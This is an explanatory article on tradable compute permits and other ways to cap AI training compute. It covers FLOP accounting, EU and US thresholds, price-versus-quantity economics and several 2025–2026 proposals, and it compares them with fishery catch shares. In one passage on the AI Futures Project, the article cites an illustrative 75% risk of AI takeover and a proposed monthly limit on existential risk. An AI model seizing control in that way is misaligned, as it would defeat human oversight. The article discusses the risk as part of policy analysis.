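# Tradable compute permits and the retirement of older chips as ways to allocate AI training

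## Training compute, AI chips and the ways to limit a quantity

A tradable compute permit is a proposed legal right to use a stated amount of computation to train artificial intelligence (AI) models within a stated period. A government would cap the total computation that permit holders may use, divide that total into permits and let holders buy and sell them. It could also attach a retirement condition, which would require a company to take older hardware out of use before receiving a permit or a new chip. No government is known to run such a market. The arguments for and against it draw on proposals, economic theory and experience with other things governments have rationed, such as fish catches, water and the right to pollute.

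### Counting operations

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them repeatedly while the model processes data. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The similar term FLOP/s means the number of operations a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

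The work runs on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and its successor the H100. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest case: an A100 with a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, running for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That assumes the chip never drops below its peak. Real chips do, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a usable estimate needs one more factor:

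training compute = chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved × seconds

If a developer runs 20,000 A100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the training run uses 20,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6), or roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Calculated at peak performance, the same run comes to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times as much, so any permit scheme would need a rule for which figure counts.

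The run also amounts to 43.2 million chip-hours (20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). Chip-hours are easy to get from a data centre's records, but they are a poor unit for comparing generations of hardware. An H100 has a peak of roughly 990 trillion FLOP/s in the same number format, about three times that of the A100, so a limit in chip-hours would favour whoever owns the newest chips.

A language model uses compute at several stages. In pretraining, it learns from a very large, general collection of data. Developers then refine it by fine-tuning on smaller, specialised datasets and by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but for a system with hundreds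 of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Pretraining accounted for so much of training compute in 2024 that Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count nothing else. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case and, excluding one small robotics model, at 14% in the largest case they knew of. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to which Heim contributed, took close to the opposite position. It recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, with exclusions only on stated criteria. Developers had meanwhile found other ways to make models more capable: longer reasoning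 at the moment of use, training data generated by other models, and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Much of this computation is technically inference but is done for training, so a cap on training compute needs a rule for whether to count it.

### Why anyone would limit compute

The most prominent reason to limit training compute is to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors, following regular patterns called scaling laws. They also get better at practical tasks, though less predictably. If methods stay the same, limiting compute therefore limits capability.

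Some people care more about who gets to use the compute. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, complains that AI gives a handful of companies too much power. Reserving part of a compute cap for universities and small firms might spread access, while giving all of it to present users would entrench them. Critics on the right already make that objection to rules that would slow AI down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that such rules would impose burdens only rich, established developers could carry.

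Around 45 local measures on data centres were on American ballots in the November 2026 midterms, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Tom's Hardware tracking cited by Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Voters worried mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A cap on training would do little to address these concerns, because operators could switch the same chips to inference and draw the same power.

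Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical and countable. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and employees who leave can take their knowledge of an algorithm with them. Chips are hard to copy and come from a very specific supply chain, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to hold AI back. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute with little effort before the run starts, and that a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing how the model works. They also note that training runs that use more compute cost more, so rules that apply only above a high compute threshold don't affect small developers.

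The main doubt about a cap is that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler point out that some very large models may be of little concern, while some small ones could be dangerous. They cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that it should generally not determine on its own what safeguards a developer must finally adopt. A cap relies much more heavily on compute as a measure of risk, because a filter that catches a harmless model only makes the developer pay for unnecessary tests, while a binding cap can prevent the model from being trained at all.

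### Four tools

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a single model's developer has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, which the imaginary run of 20,000 chips would cross. A threshold does not limit the total compute used by all developers. Ten developers could each train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP between them, and none would have the extra duties. A developer that meets the duties can also use as much compute as it likes.

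A tax sets a price for each unit of compute and lets users decide how much to use. At an illustrative rate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the developer would owe about $19 million for the same run and would decide whether the model was worth it.

Under a fixed quota, an authority sets the amount each user gets, and users may not transfer any of it. The nearest example in AI is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to roughly 150 countries, by Jones's count in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (2025). It never took full effect because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The rule was also closer to a capacity limit, which restricts the stock of hardware, than to a limit on the work done with that hardware.

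Tradable permits keep the total fixed but let users buy and sell shares of it. If two developers each hold permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one needs only 3 × 10^25, it can sell permits for the remaining 2 × 10^25 to the other, which may then use 7 × 10^25. The total is still 10^26. The European Union has run this kind of market for carbon dioxide since 2005.

### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

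If a regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to developers and what harm it did, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator has to commit to one of them before knowing what compliance will cost. His answer depends on how fast the harm from an additional unit grows as the total grows, compared with how fast the cost of giving up another unit grows as users cut back.

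In this example with invented figures, a unit is 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator calculates that the right total is 100 units, where the value of one more unit to developers equals the harm it does. The regulator can impose a cap of 100 units or a tax that should lead developers to choose 100. Compute then turns out to be worth $10 million more per unit than anyone expected.

Suppose harm rises steeply, so that each extra unit does $4 million more harm than the one before and is worth only $1 million less. With hindsight, the right total was 102 units. The cap holds use at 100, and society loses $10 million. Under the tax, developers expand until the value of another unit falls to the tax rate, which happens at 110 units, and the loss is $160 million. If the two slopes are swapped, harm grows slowly and developers' costs of cutting back grow fast. The right total is again 102 and the cap again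 loses $10 million, but the tax leads to 102.5 units and a loss of about $0.6 million.

In general, if h is the slope of the harm, v the slope of the value to developers and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about that value, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is σ²(v − h)/(2v²). The tax is therefore safer when v exceeds h, as when costs rise steeply, and the cap is safer when h exceeds v, as when harm rises steeply past some level.

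Whether harm rises steeply with compute is a disputed empirical question. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and that performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sceptics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. If the ability to help build a weapon appears as suddenly as arithmetic seemed to, harm rises sharply at some level of compute, and Weitzman's rule favours a quantity limit.

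But that cliff would depend on the compute used to train a single model. A cap of 10^27 FLOP on a whole country allows a hundred models of 10^25 or one model of 10^27, and only the second would reach it. So the argument from sudden capabilities supports a ceiling per model more directly than a cap on the total. The total matters more if the danger comes from the overall speed of research, which depends on thousands of experiments as well as the largest run. For electricity, the harm from one more megawatt-hour is probably fairly constant until the grid is close to its limit, so a tax looks like the better fit. Weitzman's comparison concerns how much compute people use in total, so it doesn't address who gets access.

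### Law and debate at the end of 2026

Existing law on training compute consists of thresholds. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024. In 2025 he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to disclose certain safety information and report serious incidents.

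A stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September 2026. It would also pause work on advanced models until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that the pause would cover models that take at least 10^25 operations to train, a figure that would be adjusted yearly. Landes calls this a hard computational ceiling, but it would apply to each model separately and would not limit the number of models below it. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

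Pressure to slow down has also come from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, as Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back releases is a much weaker commitment than slowing development,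 and it would not reduce training compute.

Amodei's plan included coordination among developers in democratic countries, which the law firm Holland & Knight reads as extending to limits on training compute. The firm says companies could not safely agree on such limits by themselves, because American antitrust law treats a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its motive, and a court might view a joint limit on compute as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. A cap imposed by the state would have a different legal status from a private agreement.

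Other proposals restrict how companies use compute without capping how much they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Because the rule fixes proportions, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double the amount of compute it uses for this purpose. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would also move resources away from the riskiest research, but only once automated research passes a danger threshold. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing exceed its drawbacks.

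At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable and set out principles for legislation. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and safety thresholds that the company must meet before continuing. None of the principles in that summary caps the total compute of a company or a country.

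The press coverage of late November and early December doesn't mention any enacted cap of that kind either. American AI legislation had largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though the Democrats' victory in the midterms may change that. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats.

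## What a tradable compute permit is, and the designs proposed so far

None of the laws and bills described so far creates a tradable right to use compute. Tradable compute permits exist only as proposals in a few papers and essays, which differ even on whether the permits should cover training. A complete design needs seven parts: a covered activity, a unit, a cap, a rule on who may hold permits, a right to sell them, a duration and a penalty for using more compute than the permits allow.

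### The parts of a permit

Suppose a government issues 1,000 permits, each allowing its holder to use 10^24 FLOP to train AI models during 2028, for a total cap of 10^27 FLOP. Registered AI developers may hold permits and sell them to each other. Unused permits lapse at the end of the year, and a developer that has used more compute than its permits cover pays $50 million for each missing permit.

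A developer can need ten times as many permits if they cover research as well as final training runs. Developers run many experiments before they train the model they release, and the blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final training run uses only about 10% of the compute that goes into research and development. On that estimate, a developer whose final run takes 10^26 FLOP uses another 9 × 10^26 on research. If each permit covers 10^24 FLOP, the developer would need 100 permits for the final run alone, or 1,000 if research also required them.

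The rule on who may hold permits determines who can enter the market. If only developers may hold them, there may be too few buyers and sellers to set a reliable price. If anyone may hold them, a charity worried about AI could buy 50 permits and leave them unused, which would lower the total from 1,000 to 950. Environmental groups have done this with American permits for sulphur dioxide.

How long a permit stays valid matters because development is uneven from year to year. If the cap is 1,000 permits a year and developers use 900 in 2028 and bank the other 100, they can use 1,100 in 2029. A cap that allows banking therefore limits total use over several years, not use in each year.

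The penalty also sets a ceiling on the permit price, since no developer would pay $60 million for a permit when the fine for going without one is $50 million. Once the price reaches that ceiling, developers can exceed the cap by paying the fine, so the cap works like a tax. The European Union's carbon market avoids this by making a company pay the fine and also hand over the missing permits later.

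### Trade without a cap, and caps without trade

Several other proposals share some of these parts. A futures contract commits two parties to a sale on a later date at a price they agree now. A developer that expects to need 10 million H100-hours in six months could fix the price at $2.50 an hour, or $25 million. If the rental price then rises to $3, the developer saves $5 million. The owner of the chips gives up that gain in return for a guaranteed income, which makes it easier to borrow for a new data centre.

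Salmon (2025) argued in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that AI's next stage will require making compute a tradable commodity, and compared this to the oil futures and spectrum auctions that drew investment into their industries. Such a market has no cap and is meant to increase the supply of compute. Under a permit scheme, a developer would need a permit to train as well as access to chips. Suppose training is worth $3 per chip-hour to the marginal developer, and a tight cap leaves some chips unused. If the rental price falls to $2 per chip-hour, a permit for one chip-hour is worth the remaining $1.

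Other proposals have a firm limit but nothing to trade. One draft treaty would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, with security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The participating states would review both figures at least once a year, and a new international agency could adjust them. The limit applies to each system separately, like the thresholds in current law, so a developer that trained none would have no unused allowance to sell, although the draft's summary calls it a global compute cap. The treaty would be far stricter than the EU's AI Act. It would ban the development, possession and use of systems above its ceiling, which is a tenth of the amount at which the Act's extra duties begin. The website Keep the Future Human likewise calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, combined with a rate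 limit.

Export quotas limit total chip exports rather than chip use. Under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, a country could not sell its unused allocation to a neighbour. In January 2026 the United States adopted a different kind of quota, which caps sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China in proportion to the chip's US sales. If the ratio were one to two, a manufacturer that sold 800,000 chips in the United States could ship 400,000 to China, and if US sales doubled, so would the quota. This quota limits China's share relative to America's but does not cap the combined total.

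Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has suggested another exchange, which he calls "compute-for-access". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a country building data centres to relieve AI companies' shortage of inference capacity. In return, the companies would guarantee the country access to their best models, on terms at least as good as those for commercial customers in the United States. This barter between a government and companies requires no cap, and it would add to the world's stock of compute.

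### Permits weighted by risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a regulator can let a power station and a steelworks trade permits without worrying about which one pollutes. But one more FLOP of frontier research is not equivalent to one more FLOP at a startup, so felipecalerof finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon. A market would move compute permits to the highest bidder, which might well be the developer doing the most dangerous work.

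*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by Joel Christoph in February 2026, proposes compute permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would first decide which runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period and issue permits in units of compute, at least some of them by auction. Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School whose research, according to the World Economic Forum, includes tradable compute permits as a way to align safety incentives across countries.

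Independent evaluators assess each developer, and their findings go into a risk multiplier that determines how many permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse lower the multiplier, while weak safeguards raise it. Developers may trade their permits. To enforce the limit, the regulator conducts random audits and raises the penalties for repeated violations. Christoph doesn't think the regulator needs to monitor every training run as it happens if complying is cheaper than cheating.

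He gives no values for the multiplier. The figures below assume 100 permits, each for 10^24 FLOP, and a market price of $10 million per permit.

| Risk multiplier | Permits needed per unit | Units that 100 permits cover | Permit cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 125 | $8 million |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | $10 million |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 67 | $15 million |

For a training run of 50 units, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 pays $350 million less than one with a multiplier of 1.5. That saving gives developers a much stronger reason to invest in safety than a voluntary commitment does.

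But the total amount of compute now depends on the multipliers. The same 100 permits cover 125 units if every developer is at 0.8 and 67 if every developer is at 1.5. The weighted total is 100 in both cases. If the multiplier measured danger accurately, the weighted total would be the right quantity to fix, because 125 units of careful work would then pose no more risk than 67 units of careless work.

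Trade in weighted permits also changes the total amount of compute used, which does not happen with unweighted permits. Suppose a careful developer needs 0.8 permits per unit of compute, a careless one needs 1.5, and each holds 50 permits. They can use 62.5 and 33.3 units, a total of about 96. If a unit of compute is worth $20 million to both, the careful developer will pay up to $25 million for a permit and the careless one only about $13 million. The careless developer therefore sells. Once it has sold all its permits, they are with the safer company, as Christoph intends, but total use has risen to 125 units, an increase of 30%.

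Errors in the multiplier would also change the total amount of compute. If developers learn what evaluators look for and the average multiplier drifts from 1.2 to 0.8 without any real gain in safety, the same permits cover 50% more compute. A regulator could issue fewer permits as multipliers fall, so that 80 permits at 0.8 again cover 100 units. Each developer would still gain by being safer than its rivals, but the industry as a whole would get no extra compute by improving. The regulator could also set a second cap on unweighted compute, say at 110 units, which would apply regardless of evaluation results.

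A developer also needs to know its multiplier before a training run, but the model that evaluators would most like to examine doesn't exist until afterwards. Evaluators could set a provisional multiplier based on the company's safeguards and earlier models, then revise it once the new model is ready, but this could leave the developer far short of permits. If it expected a multiplier of 0.8, held 100 permits and used 125 units of compute, a final multiplier of 1.5 would raise its obligation to 187.5 permits. It would have to find another 87.5 after the run.

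The multiplier would also give considerable power to whoever controls it. The AI Futures Project criticises regulation by risk assessment in general for this reason. It argues that limits on compute apply to all companies equally, whereas an assessment depends on someone's judgement, and bias in that judgement is hard to prove. Under Christoph's scheme, a government that wanted to punish a company could raise its multiplier from 0.8 to 1.5 and nearly double what it pays for each unit of compute.

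Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and treats permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He names three design problems: deciding which runs are high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting work to stay below the threshold, and preventing the monitoring system from being used for government surveillance. He argues that bank regulators already manage similar trade-offs. They require banks to hold capital according to the riskiness of their loans, so a $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50, and they have to deal with banks that game the weights.

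His main evidence that such a system can work is the EU's carbon market. Regulators at first issued too many permits, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, though recessions, cheaper renewable energy and other climate policies also contributed. The carbon market offers little guidance on risk multipliers, because every tonne counts the same.

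### A cap-and-trade design for inference

The most detailed design, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), covers the use of finished models but not training. Marco Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Amrit Singh Bedi, of the University of Central Florida, published it in January and revised it in May. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it for 2026 under another title, *Position*, which marks it as a paper that argues for a view. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's environmental impact and make it easier for universities and small companies to compete, and they expect these changes to also help with safety.

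They fear that a cap on all the compute used in AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They consider inference a better target because AI companies earn most of their revenue from it and because research attributes an outsized share of AI's emissions to it. They estimate that a typical query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, OpenAI would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year on inference, which they round to 10^27, close to the amount it takes to train a leading model. They estimate that this inference would use around 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, producing about 350 tons of carbon dioxide.

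For training, they outline only a deposit, which a developer would pay before a run in proportion to the energy it expected to use. The developer would get part of the deposit back if the training or the finished model proved efficient. In a safety version, the developer would get the deposit back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period.

Under the inference scheme, every company above a certain level of use would receive a free annual allowance, measured in electrical power. Companies could sell what they did not need or bank it for later years, and those that used too much would face severe penalties. The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each company's allowance follows a formula taken from carbon markets:

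A = O × B × C

A is the allowance. O is the company's output, here the number of FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for the energy each FLOP should take, and C is an assistance factor, normally 1, that the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish earlier violations. Bornstein and Bedi express the benchmark in watts per FLOP, but the correct unit for energy per operation is joules.

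For example, a company that uses 10^27 FLOP a year would get an allowance of 2 × 10^15 joules, or about 556 gigawatt-hours, if the benchmark were 2 trillionths of a joule per FLOP (an invented figure) and the assistance factor were 1. If its hardware and software need 20% less energy than the benchmark, it uses 445 gigawatt-hours and can sell the remaining 111. If they need 25% more, it uses 695 and has to buy another 139.

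To show that the system reduces computation, the paper models a company that weighs performance against cost. The company's errors fall as it uses more compute, in proportion to 1/x^k, where x is the amount of compute and k describes how quickly performance improves. Each unit costs a. Without regulation the company keeps adding compute until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens at

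x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If the company can sell unused allowances at a price b, every unit it uses also costs it the money from a sale. The effective cost rises from a to a + b, and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the unregulated company uses 10 units. At a permit price of 0.1, it uses about 3. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that rational companies will always use less compute under their system, which is true in the model for any positive permit price.

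The paper's mathematics is correct, but its results depend mostly on two assumptions. The criticisms below come from working through the equations and do not appear in the paper.

The paper assumes a permit price, but in a real market the price depends on how many permits there are and how many companies want them. If ten identical companies each had an allowance of 5 units and the price were 0.1, each would want to use 3 units and sell 2, so there would be 20 units for sale and no buyers. The price would have to fall to 0.03 before each company was willing to use all 5 of its units. If each allowance were 10 units, the price would be zero and no company would reduce its use. The reduction therefore depends on how tight the cap is, which the model leaves out.

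The finding that companies can end up better off rests on the same assumption. In the model, a company with an allowance of 10 units and a price of 0.1 cuts its use to 3 and sells the other 7, which raises its score from −0.2 to about 0.34. In a closed market, other companies have to buy those 7 units, so permit sales only move money between companies. As a group, the companies therefore cannot do better in this model than they did without a cap, though efficient ones may gain at the expense of the rest.

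The more serious problem is that the allocation formula doesn't match the model. The model treats a company's allowance as fixed, but under the formula the allowance depends on how much compute the company uses. A company exactly at the benchmark receives an allowance equal to its use. If it cuts its use from 10 units to 3, its allowance also falls from 10 to 3, so it has nothing to sell and no reason to cut.

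If r is the share of a company's use that its free allowance covers, the best choice becomes (k/(a + b(1 − r)))^(1/(k+1)). With the same values as before, the results are:

| How the company receives its allowance | Compute it chooses to use |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed amount, as in the paper's model | 3.0 |
| 90% of current use | 7.1 |
| 100% of current use | 10 |
| 105% of current use | 14.1 |

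A company slightly better than the benchmark therefore has a reason to expand, because each extra unit of compute brings a little spare allowance to sell. The effect would be slower if the regulator based allowances on a rolling average of past years, as the EU does and as the paper mentions, but a company planning several years ahead would still take it into account.

All companies would still have a reason to save energy on each operation, which is the paper's central aim. But the scheme sets no firm limit on total allowances. If every company doubled its use, the formula would double the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies improve, and total computation to fall with it. But if the benchmark and the energy per FLOP both halve, a company can do as much computing as before on half the electricity. The EU can use a similar formula without losing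 control because its free permits come out of a fixed overall total, which the AI scheme would also need.

Alternatively, a regulator could base allowances on use in a fixed earlier period, which is called grandfathering. The formula is then A = γ × H, where H is the company's historical use and γ is a fraction that shrinks over time. A company could no longer enlarge its allowance by using more compute, so the paper's model would apply. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarks, citing research that grandfathering does less to encourage investment in efficient technology. Grandfathering also favours companies that used a lot of compute in the chosen period.

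They cite DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient. The Chinese company came close to the leading models at a fraction of the cost while American export rules limited its access to the best chips. DeepSeek's methods were real advances, but one company's success cannot show how much of its work on efficiency was due to the export rules, since developers can profit from cheaper models with or without such rules. Efficiency gains also work against a cap meant to slow the growth of capabilities, because a developer that does more with each FLOP gets further under the same cap.

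### Slowing development without trade

Some of the most specific recent proposals for slowing AI development do not use a market. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States and proposed starting with the simplest.

The government could enforce a temporary pause on improving frontier models by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Companies could not train frontier models during the pause, but they could still prepare training data before it began, and their human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

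The next option is the split described earlier, with at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. To stop companies from getting around the limits through their customers, the rules would forbid them to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI systems. The safety share could begin at 5% and rise to 25% once auditors had worked out what companies must publish. Auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety work, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the full cost and have to publish the results for its competitors to use. Some of the published research would still make models more capable. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of compute, so the 5% left for capabilities would have the effect of 10%.

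Instead of that split, the government could require companies to automate AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most when progress was fastest, since a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest one. A fixed division of compute would instead add most of its extra time while capabilities were fairly low, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is less valuable.

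The last option, which the paper says would be ideal if done well, is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies were each at that level, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months. The paper calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with the American standard for aircraft, which allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It suggests this threshold because, in an illustrative case, it puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed.

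None of the four options allows companies to trade. The closest is a provision that lets a company meet its safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profit groups. Adding a market could defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to slow the leading developer. If two equally large companies may each spend 5% of their compute on making models more capable, and the leader buys the other's share, the leader can spend 10%. The total is unchanged, but the leader may now advance twice as fast as intended.

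felipecalerof also leaves trade out, and would combine a hard cap on the compute that companies put into research and development with a progressive tax below it. A separate limit on individual training runs would serve as a safeguard against evasion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays nothing on its first 20 units, $1 million on each of the next 40 and $5 million on each unit from there up to a cap of 100. A company that uses 80 units owes $140 million, while two companies that use 40 each owe $40 million between them. The tax therefore makes it expensive to concentrate research in one company, whereas in an ordinary permit market the largest developer pays the same price for its eightieth unit as a small one pays for its first.

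## Quotas for fish and water, and where compute differs

Several governments have run markets in tradable fish and water quotas for decades. These markets are the closest thing to a practical test of compute permits, but their results apply to compute only where the same causes are present.

### How a catch share works

Fishery managers start with a stock assessment, an estimate of how many fish there are and how quickly they reproduce. From this they set the total allowable catch, the weight of fish the whole fleet may take that year. A catch share entitles its holder to a fixed percentage of the total. With a 2% share and a total of 50,000 tonnes, the holder may catch 1,000 tonnes. If the next assessment is worse and managers cut the total to 40,000 tonnes, the same share allows 800 tonnes. A catch share that its holder can sell is an individual transferable quota, or ITQ.

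A simple textbook model shows where a figure like 50,000 tonnes might come from. Suppose a stock of S tonnes grows each year by

growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the area can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. If K is 400,000 tonnes and r is 0.5, growth is fastest at a stock of 200,000 tonnes, which adds 50,000 tonnes a year. The fleet can take that much indefinitely. A stock of 100,000 tonnes adds only 37,500, so a catch of 50,000 would shrink it by 12,500 tonnes in the first year and by more in the second. Real assessments are more elaborate and quite uncertain, but they give the cap a basis in biology.

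Fishery managers allocate percentages of the total catch over a long period because the total has to change with the fish stock. Resources' *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries* contrasts this with permits for air pollution. Percentage shares could also be useful for compute. If a developer held 2% of a 1,000-unit cap and the regulator lowered the cap to 800, the developer's entitlement would fall from 20 units to 16 without the regulator having to buy permits back.

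Under the older system, managers set only a total catch and closed the season once the fleet had reached it. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, trace the resulting race to the lack of secure rights. Nobody owns the fish, so everyone tries to catch them before they are gone. Fishers buy bigger boats and engines than they need, take more risks at sea and land their catch all at once, which pushes down the price. A limit on the fleet's total catch leaves fish for the future, but it doesn't remove the reason to race and can make the race worse. By contrast, a fisher guaranteed 1,000 tonnes can catch them in any month of the season.

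### Did catch shares slow the race and save the fish?

There is fairly good evidence that catch shares reduce racing. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), the same three economists compared changes in the timing of the catch in 39 American catch-share fisheries with those in similar fisheries that did not adopt shares at the same time. Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that it took about a month longer, on average, to bring in 80% of the catch. The season became shorter in a handful of cases, usually for cheaper fish in fisheries with several species. She suggests that crews caught these fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

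Catch shares may also protect fish stocks, though this is less clear. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) assembled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had ITQs by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to that point. By 2003, ITQ fisheries were about half as likely as the others to be in collapse.

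They then tried to rule out the possibility that ITQs had simply gone to healthier fisheries. When they matched ITQ fisheries with comparable ones by ecosystem, genus or species, each year under ITQs lowered the collapse rate by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, about enough to offset the yearly rise of 0.5 points elsewhere. In a simulation where every fishery had switched to ITQs in 1970, 9% were in collapse by 2003, compared with about 27% in reality.

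One weakness is that Costello and colleagues measured collapse by catch, which can also fall because managers have cut the limit to let a stock recover, or because nobody wants to buy that fish. They accepted that data on the stocks themselves would be better, but no worldwide database existed. *Fisheries Management under Individual Transferable Quota* (Oostdijk, 2021) also points out that the comparison group combined fisheries under many kinds of management with fisheries that had none. The result therefore can't distinguish the effect of tradable shares from the effect of having any limit.

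Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, raise the further objection that governments may introduce quotas because of how a fishery is already doing. They found that fisheries with and without property rights had been on different paths before the change, which would bias a simple comparison. They therefore looked at whether a country already used quotas for other things, such as forests, hunting or pollution. That should depend more on the country's preference for markets than on the state of its fish, although countries that use quotas elsewhere may also police their fisheries better.

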